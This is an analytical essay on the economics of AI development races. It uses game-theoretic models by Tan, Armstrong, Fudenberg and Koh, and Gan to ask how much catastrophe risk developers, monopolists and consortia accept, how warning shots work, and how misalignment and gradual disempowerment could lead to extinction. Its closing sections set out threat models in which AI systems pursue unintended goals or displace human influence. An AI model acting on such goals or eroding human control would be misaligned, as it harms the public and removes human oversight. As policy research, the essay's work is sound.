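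A state is often unsure what its rival will do. If D is 20, it should be careful only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the rival will be careful too. If D is 90, a 21% chance is enough, and if D is 900, about 2%. So a state needs less trust in its rival to be careful when the shared disaster is larger. This supports Shah's expectation as long as neither state is nearly certain that the other will race.

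If D is 90 and a disaster would harm only the state that caused it, care would be each state's best choice whatever its rival did, so neither would need to trust the other. A state would expect to lose 5 by joining a race and nothing by staying out. If the disaster would harm both states, whether care is the best choice depends on what the rival does.

Tan replies that the RAND model describes the moment before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each player assumes the other will accelerate. Tan points out that the American and Chinese efforts sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. This fits the cancellation effect but is weak evidence for it, because leaders who thought the risk was small would also have sped up.

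States can also have reason to wait after a race has begun. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, states keep learning, and one that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk. Suppose two states are level, and a cautious early deployment has an 11.5% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise, the race continues, so about 8% of the deployments that end it are disasters. A state that waits until one of them has mastered the technology has an even chance of losing, so its expected harm from waiting is e/2, where e is the harm from losing as a fraction of the harm from a disaster. If each state expects the other to wait, waiting is better when e is at most 0.16, which means that a disaster is at least about six times as bad as losing.

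### A race that firms can slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

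In their model, each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of a firm's full speed. If the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the current level of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as that gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a lower rate β.

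Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind tries to catch up, and two firms that are level advance together only as fast as safety does. A firm that is ahead chooses when to slow down and let its rival draw level. The outcome depends on the effective hazard h, the constant rate of disaster that would lower the value of racing as much as the actual risk does.

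| Effective hazard | Which of the two is an equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| h < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either | 0.5 to 1 |
| h > (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit comes from comparing both firms' payoffs when they race with their payoffs when they pace. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of profits, because both firms improve faster, but it also exposes them to the hazard h. When h is below the limit, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so neither has a reason to slow down.

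At the upper limit, a firm that is ahead finds it worthwhile to slow down even if its rival never does. It gives up (1 − g)α of its profit growth but avoids the hazard for a while. Above the limit, the hazard outweighs the growth, so firms would not both keep racing. More complicated equilibria may exist besides these two.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With h at 0.9, two level firms each earn 0.4, in units of their current profit, if they pace forever, and about 0.345 if they race. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival continues at full speed, the leader earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. So a firm loses a little by slowing down alone, but both firms gain much more if the rival slows down too.

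Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, firms would lose so much growth by waiting for safety to catch up that they race even under the pacing strategy. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from ½ to 0.8 in the example, the two limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

Fudenberg and Koh's conclusions differ from Tan's mainly because the models differ in what a player can achieve by holding back. In Tan's model, if one player doesn't launch, the other launches at the same moment and at the same risk, so holding back loses the prize without making anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety, so a leader that slows down lowers the risk immediately. Its rival may eventually catch up, but the rival also has profits to protect and can choose to slow down.

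AI companies release new models every few months and can change their pace between releases. Two paused some of their work in 2026 after security incidents. In this respect, the current race looks more like the one Fudenberg and Koh describe. Tan's assumption would fit better if one launch could decide the race permanently and a rival were ready to launch at almost the same time.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only because a disaster would end their profits, not because they fear death or worry about victims. A partial catastrophe that closed both firms would therefore restrain them as much as extinction, while one that left both in business would not restrain them. Suppose disasters of all kinds occur at a constant rate of 1.2 while firms are ahead of safety. If every disaster closes both firms, the rate exceeds the upper limit of 1, and they will not keep racing. If only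 a third do, the rate that matters to the firms is 0.4, and they race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

### What rivals know about each other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and e = m = 1, the risk is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability. It rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability or if all capabilities are public. In the public case, the stronger team always wins, but it is only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes very little care in a close race.

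Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where firms see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, as when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. A firm that has agreed to pace can then secretly go at full speed and build a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard is between the two limits and never rises above the upper one, firms cannot sustain pacing once the delay is long enough. If the effective hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can continue however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, follow a company's internal progress.

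The results differ because the teams in the older model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. Knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. The firms in the newer model can slow down together and speed up again if one cheats, but only when each can see what the other is doing.

According to Tan, monitoring can calm a race while it shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end of the race, it could make matters worse, because a state that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

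## What changes when only one developer is left

A sole developer can avoid a disaster by holding back, so it weighs the whole loss it would suffer against the prize. A developer in a race may suffer a disaster even if it holds back, because its rival may cause one. It therefore weighs only the part of the loss that it could escape by letting the rival go first.

### Losses that depend on who launches

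Tan assumes that a disaster costs both players the same amount, and he leaves unequal losses to future research. The formulas and figures here extend his payoffs to cover them, for a race in which the winner takes the whole prize. V is the prize, I the cost of launching and p the risk of disaster. A player loses D₁ if its own AI causes the disaster and D₂ if its rival's AI does. Launching first is at least as good as following if

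(1 − p)V − pD₁ − I ≥ −pD₂

so a racing player's accepted risk is

p* = (V − I) / (V + D₁ − D₂).

A sole developer that doesn't launch gets zero, so its accepted risk is

p* = (V − I) / (V + D₁).

A sole developer considers its full loss from a disaster it causes, whereas a racing player considers only the difference between that loss and D₂, its loss if the rival causes the disaster. Suppose V is 100 and I is 10. If a disaster would cost a player 100 whoever caused it, the player accepts a 90% risk in a race and 45% alone. If the same loss would fall only on the player that caused the disaster, D₂ is zero and the player accepts 45% with or without a rival. Tan's proposed collateral works in a similar way, because only the player that launches can forfeit it.

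A disaster might also mostly spare the side that launches. A runaway cyberweapon that avoids its maker's networks could cause a loss of 5 for the launching state and 50 for the other. In a race, each state would then launch even if the disaster were certain, since it would rather lose 15 by launching, including the launch cost, than lose 50 from the other state's launch.

The two states may also stand to lose different amounts. If one would lose 5 in any disaster and the other 195, whoever caused it, both still accept a 90% risk while they race, because each state's own loss is the same whether it leads or follows. Without a rival, the first would accept a risk of 86% and the second 31%. It therefore matters a great deal which state is left as the sole developer, although the difference in their losses had no effect on the race.

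### How much ending the race helps

The table compares three disasters, with V at 100 and I at 10 as before. Two of them do the same total harm, 200, but to different people. The third is the extinction case again, now counting the deaths of everyone outside the race, valued at 10,000.

| Who bears the harm | Accepted risk in a race | Accepted risk of a sole developer | Accepted risk of a social planner |
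|---|---|---|---|
| Two players lose 100 each | 90% | 45% | 30% |
| Two players lose 5 each, outsiders lose 190 | 90% | 86% | 30% |
| Two players lose 100 each, outsiders lose 10,000 | 90% | 45% | 0.9% |

Ending the race closes three quarters of the gap between the risk the players accept and the risk the planner accepts when the players bear all the harm, but only 7% when outsiders bear most of it. In the second case, the developer had little to fear from the disaster even during the race, so removing its competitors makes it only slightly more cautious.

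Tan's planner counts only the two players' losses, which makes a sole developer look much closer to the social ideal than it would be in an extinction. When the planner also counts outsiders' deaths, the sole developer still accepts a 45% risk, about fifty times what the planner would accept.

The planner's figures also assume that the developer receives the entire benefit of the AI. If outsiders would gain 10,000 from success in the extinction case, as much as they would lose from failure, the planner would accept a 50% risk, slightly more than the sole developer would. The gap in the last row therefore depends on the benefit going mainly to the developer.

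Ending the race changes the launch decision only if the actual risk lies between the highest risk a developer would accept during the race and the highest it would accept alone. At an actual risk of 60%, a sole developer would refuse to launch if it stood to lose 100 but would launch if it stood to lose 5. At 20%, it would launch in all three cases. A sole developer's other advantage is that it can wait for the risk to fall.

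### A lead as a temporary monopoly

A developer may also have this advantage temporarily, before a rival can deploy. Tan describes a "monopolist interval", in which the leader knows from reliable monitoring that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. During this interval, the leader need not fear being overtaken, so it can launch only if it expects to gain from doing so.

How much a lead reduces the risk depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the risk starts at 60% and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate of 20% a year. A leader that would lose 100 in a disaster waits until the risk reaches 45%, which takes about 17 months. A two-year lead is long enough for that. With a one-year lead, the risk is still 49% when the rival catches up, and the leader launches anyway because the race has resumed, though the risk is 11 percentage points lower than at the start.

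Under Tan's rule, a leader that would lose only 5 does not use the interval. It accepts a risk of up to 86%, so it launches on the first day, when the risk is 60%. In practice it might wait a little longer to make its prize more secure. How long depends on what it would lose by waiting.

### Models in which caution is free

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team would run no risk. Safety lowers a team's score, but the score matters only for beating other teams, and a lone team finishes first at any safety level. Its expected payoff is its chance of success, so it chooses full safety.

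A lone team wins without cutting corners, so it has no reason to risk a disaster that would deprive it of its prize, whether that disaster is extinction or a partial catastrophe that falls entirely on strangers. The model's formula for two or more teams, s = m/(en), does not apply here because it assumes that a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners. With one team, m at 0.5 and e at 1, it would wrongly give a safety level of 50%.

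Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. With e = m = 1, merging the last two teams would lower the risk from 50% to zero. Merging looks so valuable because the model includes no budget for safety work and no reason to hurry except the rival. Similarly, in the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state with no rival could wait without penalty until it had mastered the technology and could deploy it without risk.

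Even a modest cost of safety can lead a lone developer to prevent an extinction-level disaster but risk a partial one. Suppose the developer stands to gain a prize of 10 and can either launch now with a 50% risk of disaster or spend 7 to remove the risk. Launching safely is worth 3. If the developer would lose the prize and another 90 in an extinction-level disaster, launching now is worth −40 on average, so it pays for safety. If it would lose the prize and only another 1 in a partial disaster, while others may bear the remaining 89, launching now is worth 4.5 on average, so it takes the risk.

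### What impatience does to a sole developer

Waiting costs a developer something if it would rather have the prize sooner. Let r be its yearly discount rate and k the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Leaving out the launch cost, a launch after t years is worth

e^(−rt) [V − p(V + D)]

where p = p₀e^(−kt) and p₀ is the risk today. Delay lowers the value of the launch at a rate of r[V − p(V + D)], because the payoff comes later. It also raises the value at a rate of kp(V + D), because the launch is safer. The developer launches when the two are equal, at a risk of

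p = [r / (r + k)] × [V / (V + D)].

The second factor is the risk a developer would accept if it had to launch now or never. The first factor shows how much the option of waiting reduces the risk it would accept. If r is 5% and k is 20%, the first factor is one fifth. A developer that would lose nine times its prize then launches at a 2% risk, and one that would lose a tenth of its prize launches at 18%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first developer waits about 16 years and the second about 5.

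| Discount rate (k = 20%) | Risk at launch if D = 9V | Risk at launch if D = 0.1V |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 2% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 7% | 65% |
| Now or never | 10% | 91% |

Patience lowers both risks by the same proportion, so the developer with little to lose always runs about nine times the other's risk. If the total harm is 9V in both cases and only the developer's share differs, a planner with the same discount rate would launch at a 2% risk in both.

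Even after a race with foreign rivals ends, a leader who might lose control of the project still has a reason to hurry. The discount rate can include the chance of that loss. A president with a 25% chance each year of losing office and an ordinary discount rate of 5% would act as if r were 30%, assuming the president expects neither gain nor harm from what a successor does. The risk at launch then rises to 6% if D is 9V and to 55% if D is 0.1V.

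The formula also assumes that a disaster destroys the prize. If the prize would survive, the developer waits only until the risk has fallen to

[r / (r + k)] × (V / D).

With r at 5% and k at 20%, this threshold is 2.2% if D is 9V. If D is 0.1V, it is 200%, so the developer never waits. Safety research would then protect only other people and a small part of the developer's own wealth, while delay would cost it a year's interest on the entire prize.

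### Whether one firm is safer than two

The assumption of a fixed prize fits poorly when a firm earns more each time its AI improves. Having no rival can remove a restraint on such a firm as well as competitive pressure.

The pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, can be adapted to a firm without rivals, because one step in their proof solves the problem of a single decision-maker. As before, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firm's full speed, α is the growth rate of its profits at full speed, and h is the hazard of outrunning safety, here constant. In units of its current profit, the firm's value is

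1 / (r − gα) if it keeps pace with safety forever, and

1 / (r − α + h) if it goes at full speed forever.

The sole developer therefore lets growth outpace safety if h is below (1 − g)α. The discount rate r must be higher than α, because otherwise a firm that grew at full speed without a disaster would have infinite value.

Two firms can also pace each other at hazards somewhat below this limit. In the earlier example, with α = 2, g = ½ and r = 3, at hazards between 0.5 and 1 two firms may race or pace, while a lone firm always outruns safety. At a hazard of 0.9, the lone firm is worth 0.526 at full speed and 0.5 if it keeps pace, but two level firms are worth more if they pace.

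The lone firm is more reckless in this range because it has no rival to respond when it speeds up. If one of two firms speeds up, the other can do the same and win back some of the profits. Each knows that both would end up moving faster, so it expects to gain less from speeding up than a lone firm, which keeps the whole gain.

That conclusion depends on assuming that progress is worth as much to a lone firm as to one with a competitor. Some of a competing firm's gain comes from taking its rival's customers, which a lone firm cannot do. If the lone firm's profits would grow at a rate of 1 instead of 2, it would keep pace with safety at any hazard above 0.5. It would then be at least as careful as the two firms at every hazard.

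Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a result more favourable to having one developer. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Only pushing the frontier forward creates risk, so the risk ends when the last firm stops, while both firms keep earning from what they have built. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the frontier always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. Relative to its current profits, a firm gains at least as much from further progress when its rival is more advanced. The last firm still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

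Having one developer instead of two can reduce the risk of disaster only slightly. In an example where better technology lowers production costs, the monopolist stops at a technology level of 0.511, while two rivals stop at a level no higher than 0.588. At the example's constant hazard of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 22.5% with the monopolist and at most 25.5% with the rivals.

However, this monopolist still shares its market with a rival whose technology never improves. A firm with the market to itself gains less from cutting its costs. With the same demand, costs and hazard, its proportional gain from the first improvement would be 0.5, which only equals the hazard, so it would not start developing. In this example, removing the competitor from the market lowers the risk far more than freezing its technology does.

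One developer is therefore safer than two only in some markets. The case for a sole developer is strongest if a firm wants better AI mainly to take customers from a competitor. It is weakest if better AI would be just as profitable without a competitor, and if two competitors could see and respond to each other's progress.

Fear of death could make a lone firm more cautious. At a hazard of 0.5, the firm with α at 2 would prefer to keep pace with safety if a disaster also caused its owners a personal loss greater than the firm's value at that pace, assuming that this loss grows with the firm. Extinction could easily cause a loss that large, but a blackout in another country would not.

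### How much of the danger comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. Each wants to win a commercial prize by arriving early, and each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the paper's model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe destroys everything all three hope to gain.

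| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They develop separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the rows is more meaningful than the percentages. A single developer that owned all three stakes would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it would take into account the whole danger to those stakes and have no competitors.

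In the model, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while a single developer requires a reduction of at least 0.0025. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the difference, and the racing laboratory's neglect of the danger to the other two laboratories accounts for 0.005.

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would eliminate. The order matters because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count the full danger from their own research reinforce each other. If each laboratory counted that danger in full but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the reduction. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44%.

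Gan also finds that laboratories could match the single developer's pace without merging if each published every capability finding immediately. None could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance them all. Actual publication would achieve less because it is delayed, leaves some work secret and also helps foreign rivals.

These results all assume a catastrophe that wipes out the laboratories' own stakes, but the model can be extended to one that doesn't. Suppose a sole developer can choose between the 69-month path and the fastest path Gan considers, which takes 14.6 months and carries an 81% risk. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, the two paths are worth the following shares of the developer's stake.

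| What the developer loses in a catastrophe | Value of the slow path (6% risk) | Value of the fast path (81% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole stake | 79% | 18% |
| 5% of its stake | 84% | 93% |

A sole developer that would lose its entire stake in a catastrophe takes the slow path, while one that would lose only 5% takes the fast path, which is also better for it than any of the intermediate speeds Gan reports. Even without rivals, the second developer runs a higher risk than the three racing laboratories in the original model, because it would lose more from a few years' delay than from the catastrophe. A developer choosing between these two paths would prefer the slow one only if it would lose more than about 17% of its stake in a catastrophe.

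### Who belongs to the consortium

A consortium can be more careful than a firm or state acting alone because it includes more of the people who would suffer. The common rule in Gan's model covers only the three laboratories' stakes, not those of customers or anyone else. A consortium of governments could include people whom a merger of laboratories would leave out.

The effect depends on how much of the harm the members bear. The table uses the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a launch cost of 10 for the consortium as a whole. In the partial catastrophe, the two original developers lose 5 each and outsiders lose 190. In the extinction, the developers lose 100 each and outsiders lose 10,000. New members share the same fixed prize. The consortium acts on the sum of its members' gains and losses.

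| Members | Accepted risk of the partial catastrophe | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 86% | 45% |
| Both developers | 82% | 30% |
| Both, plus people who bear a tenth of the outsiders' harm | 70% | 6.9% |
| Both, plus people who bear half of the outsiders' harm | 44% | 1.7% |
| Everyone | 30% | 0.9% |

Extinction kills everyone, so a country's population is a good guide to its exposure, and admitting any large country makes the consortium more careful. Population can be a poor guide to exposure in a partial catastrophe. Ten rich states with well-defended power grids might add almost nothing to the share of the harm that the consortium bears, while one poor country with fragile hospitals might add a great deal. A consortium of the leading AI powers would probably contain the states best able to protect themselves, so it could be fairly careful about extinction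 and still accept very high risks of partial catastrophe for other countries.

A seat also helps only if it carries some power over the decision. Suppose ten members split the prize and the launch cost equally, and a partial catastrophe would cost them 105 in total, as in the table's fourth row. One member would bear 95 and the other nine would share 10. Under majority voting, the nine would approve a launch at a risk of up to 81%. If every member had a veto, the exposed member would block any launch with a risk above about 9%, which is stricter than the planner's 30%. If the nine could pay the exposed member to accept the danger, all ten could agree to launch at a risk of up to 44%, as the table assumes.

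## When partial and extinction-level risks have the same cause

A developer that knows which kind of catastrophe it is risking can accept an 86% risk of a partial one but only a 45% risk of extinction. It may not know, though, because the same fault in an AI system might crash a stock market or kill everyone. A developer that can't predict which will happen has to prevent the fault to save its own life, and its precautions would then protect outsiders too.

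### One fault, two outcomes

Tan uses this idea to defend collateral, the sum a developer would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. In Tan's account, both survivable disasters and extinction come from misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. At launch, the developer faces Knightian uncertainty, meaning it cannot put reliable probabilities on the possible outcomes. It therefore can't dismiss extinction, and anything that makes it check for misalignment lowers both risks. Tan applies this reasoning only to liability, but it also applies to a developer that pays for testing because its leaders are afraid to die.

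How well this protects outsiders depends on q, the share of failures that would kill everyone. Suppose the developer gains V = 10 if the AI works, gains nothing if it causes a partial disaster, and loses D = 90 if it causes extinction. The highest risk of failure the developer will accept is then V / (V + qD).

| Share of failures that kill everyone (q) | Accepted risk of failure | Resulting risk of extinction | Resulting risk of a partial disaster |
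|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| 25% | 31% | 8% | 23% |
| 10% | 53% | 5% | 47% |
| 1% | 92% | 1% | 91% |

A developer that knew a failure would be survivable would accept any risk of it. If a quarter of failures would kill everyone (q = 25%) and the developer can't tell which, it accepts at most a 31% risk of failure. This caution benefits outsiders, but it disappears as q gets small. It is also weaker if the prize survives a partial disaster. The developer then accepts up to a 40% risk of failure when q is 25%, and any risk at all when q is 10% or less.

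Knightian uncertainty supports the argument less than Tan suggests, because a developer that cannot quantify q might assume the best just as easily as the worst.

The developer must also choose to work on the fault and not just on its own exposure. A bunker for its staff lowers their chance of dying but protects no one else. A shutdown mechanism that guards only the developer's own country could turn an extinction into a partial catastrophe abroad. Suppose the risk of failure is 20% and q, the chance that a failure causes extinction, is 25%. Extinction then has a 5% chance and a partial disaster 15%. Halving either the risk of failure or q lowers the risk of extinction to 2.5%. But halving the risk of failure also cuts the risk of a partial disaster to 7.5%, while halving q raises it to 17.5%. If its prize would survive a partial disaster, a selfish developer has no reason to prefer the option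 that is better for outsiders.

### How forecasters divide the probability

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both outcomes. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *The Extinction Tournament* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as an event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median forecasts for disasters caused by AI before 2100 were as follows.

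| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The two groups disagreed widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is but much less about how that probability splits between extinction and disasters with many survivors, and both gave most of it to the latter. These shares are rough because each is a ratio of two medians, which may not match any one person's forecast. They also cover AI disasters of every kind, including misuse, so they are only a loose guide to q for misalignment.

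With q at 25%, the developer in the earlier example accepts a 31% risk of failure, assuming a partial disaster would spare its members. If the disaster killed a tenth of humanity at random, the members' own chance of dying would lower the risk it accepts to about 25%. But the tournament's definition leaves out blackouts, financial crashes and seizures of power that kill few people. Including them would raise the share of disasters that a developer could survive comfortably.

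The superforecasters seem to have thought AI catastrophes more likely than others to end in extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports their median estimates for all causes as 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. AI accounted for about a quarter of the catastrophe risk and more than a third of the extinction risk, although these shares are approximate because medians don't add up exactly.

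These forecasts are now four years old. The accuracy review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This error doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger, nor does it indicate how the division should change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion brought the specialists and generalists hardly any closer together.

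An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. This matches the experts' 2022 median, but it covers only the extreme outcome, so it can't be used to update the division.

### Harms with other causes

Misalignment is one of three causes in Grey and Segerie's classification. The second is misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm and the AI may work exactly as designed. The third is systemic, in which the way society adopts AI can lead to harms such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power, even if every system works as intended. A developer's tests for unintended goals, however thorough, don't stop a criminal from using a system that follows instructions to attack foreign hospitals, or employers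 from using one to replace their staff.

The categories overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into one category. Some misuse also threatens the developer, as when terrorists engineer a pandemic, so a selfish developer has reason to prevent it. The type of cause only imperfectly predicts whether the developer would suffer, which is what matters for outsiders.

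Alignment can even increase the danger from a developer that wants power. In an earlier example, leaders needed at least an 82% chance of success before they would try to seize control of a country. An AI that reliably obeyed them might raise their chance from 70% to 90%, so the same work that protected them from their own system would also make them willing to use it to seize control.

Suppose a developer has $6 billion to spend on safety. Misalignment and misuse each carry a 16% risk of disaster, and every $1 billion spent on either one halves its risk. A misalignment disaster would do 400 units of harm, some of it to the developer. A misuse disaster would do 100 units, all of it to outsiders.

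| Who divides the budget | Spent on misalignment | Spent on misuse | Remaining misalignment risk | Remaining misuse risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no spending) | $0 | $0 | 16% | 16% | 80 |
| Social planner | $4 billion | $2 billion | 1% | 4% | 8 |
| Selfish developer | $6 billion | $0 | 0.25% | 16% | 17 |

The developer's concern for itself cuts the expected harm from 80 to 17. Misuse accounts for 16 of the remaining 17, and doubling the budget would not reduce that, because the developer would spend the extra money on misalignment too. Some alignment work might also make misuse harder. If each $1 billion spent on alignment cut the misuse risk by a tenth, that risk would fall to 8.5%, still about twice the risk under the planner.

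A regulator could correct how the developer divides its budget without making it pay for all the harm from misuse. With a fixed budget, only the ratio between the developer's two losses affects the division. Misuse does a quarter as much harm as misalignment, so the developer will choose the planner's division if it also loses a quarter as much from misuse. If it would lose 40 in a misalignment disaster, a penalty of 10 for a misuse disaster is enough. The penalty would not correct the total budget, which a selfish developer would still set too low.

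### Disasters as warnings

A partial disaster might also protect people by frightening developers into being more careful. Tan gives three examples of such a "warning shot": a trading program that sets off a global financial crash, a power-grid system that cuts electricity to hospitals, and a group that uses an open AI model to make a new pathogen. Many people hope that such an event would lead to greater caution about AI, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

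Tan expects a partial disaster to have little effect on a race, because a loss that all players share cancels out of each player's decision to launch, even if the loss is larger. A player that thinks its rival is less careful would even speed up. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to bring about liability rules or an agreement to share the prize.

Tan's own formula gives a different result for a sole developer, which launches only if it expects to gain. With a launch cost of 10, a 20% risk and an own loss (D) of 100, the prize must be worth at least 37.5. If a warning leads the developer to raise its estimate of D to 400, the minimum rises to 112.5. A developer with a prize of 100 would launch before the warning but wait after it.

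A warning can also raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, which does affect Tan's race. When p rises from 20% to 50%, the smallest prize for which a racing player launches rises from 12.5 to 20, so a player with a prize of 100 still launches. A sole developer who would itself lose 100 in a catastrophe needs a prize of at least 120, up from 37.5, and so no longer launches for a prize of 100. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of 2026 suggest that warnings can have some effect even among rivals.

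However, a sole developer may also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster that hurts only outsiders, and conclude that failures are usually survivable. In the first table, a developer that thinks half of all failures would kill everyone accepts an 18% risk of failure. If it lowers that share to a quarter after a survivable disaster, it accepts 31%. It would then launch a system with a 25% risk of failure, which it would have refused to do before the disaster, unless the disaster also raised its estimate of that risk. A survivable failure is poor evidence about the next system if that system is much more powerful than the one that failed.

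The disaster may also make the prize look bigger, since a system that can crash financial markets by accident could be very valuable if controlled. If the estimates of V and D both double from 100 to 200, the accepted risk rises from 45% to 47.5%.

A developer may learn little about one cause of catastrophe from a warning about another. After a terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen, the developer might screen its customers more carefully but leave its alignment work unchanged. Even when the cause is misalignment, engineers may fix the visible fault and believe they have solved the underlying problem, in which case the developer's estimate of the risk falls more than the risk itself.

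A disaster could also end the developer's monopoly. Other governments might start their own projects because they no longer trust the developer, or its own government might threaten to take it over. If the developer's leaders expect to lose control soon, they have a reason to launch while they still can.

### Harm that builds up slowly

The disasters discussed so far each happen at a particular moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such catastrophes decisive and contrasts them with accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

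Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has destroyed trust in public information, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could have survived any one of these harms on its own. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, distrust hampers the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

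Civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites Covid-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted the global economy. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread everywhere, but a weaker reason to think that survivors could never rebuild. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The accumulative route may therefore lead more often to an enormous partial catastrophe than to extinction. A developer would still suffer badly, because its business needs electricity, chips and customers who can pay.

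*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to extinction that needs no sudden shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, these reasons to look after people weaken together, and companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence the laws that might restrain it.

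Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, which could lead to extinction, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and because supply chains for human goods close down.

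All of this could happen even if AIs obey their makers, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not prevent it. This is a problem for the common-cause argument, because a developer could remove every misalignment fault to save its own life and still contribute to a process that eventually kills everyone.

Having a sole developer only partly helps. A sole developer controls the supply of frontier AI and can slow the whole process, whereas one of ten equal developers would remove only a tenth of the pressure by holding back. But much of the pressure comes from competition among the companies and states that use AI. An employer that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, even if both buy from the same developer. The developer also earns more when both automate.

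### Whether a developer would feel slow harm in time

The early effects could be pleasant for almost everyone. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. Economic growth can hide the loss of influence for even longer.

A developer's owners would probably notice the problem later than most people, because they live on profits. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40, and the developer gets 5% of the capital income. If AI triples output and the workers' share falls to 10%, wages drop from 60 to 30 while the developer's income rises from 2 to 13.5. The owners would lose too if AI systems came to make decisions that were too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, but by then the process might be irreversible.

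Even a developer that foresees the danger has less reason to prevent a loss if its leaders may die before it happens. In the earlier example, the chance of dying first reduced a loss of 90 in thirty years to an expected loss of about 43. Discounting at 5% a year reduces it further, to just under 10, so a leader who collects a prize of 10 in the meantime would accept even certain extinction in thirty years.

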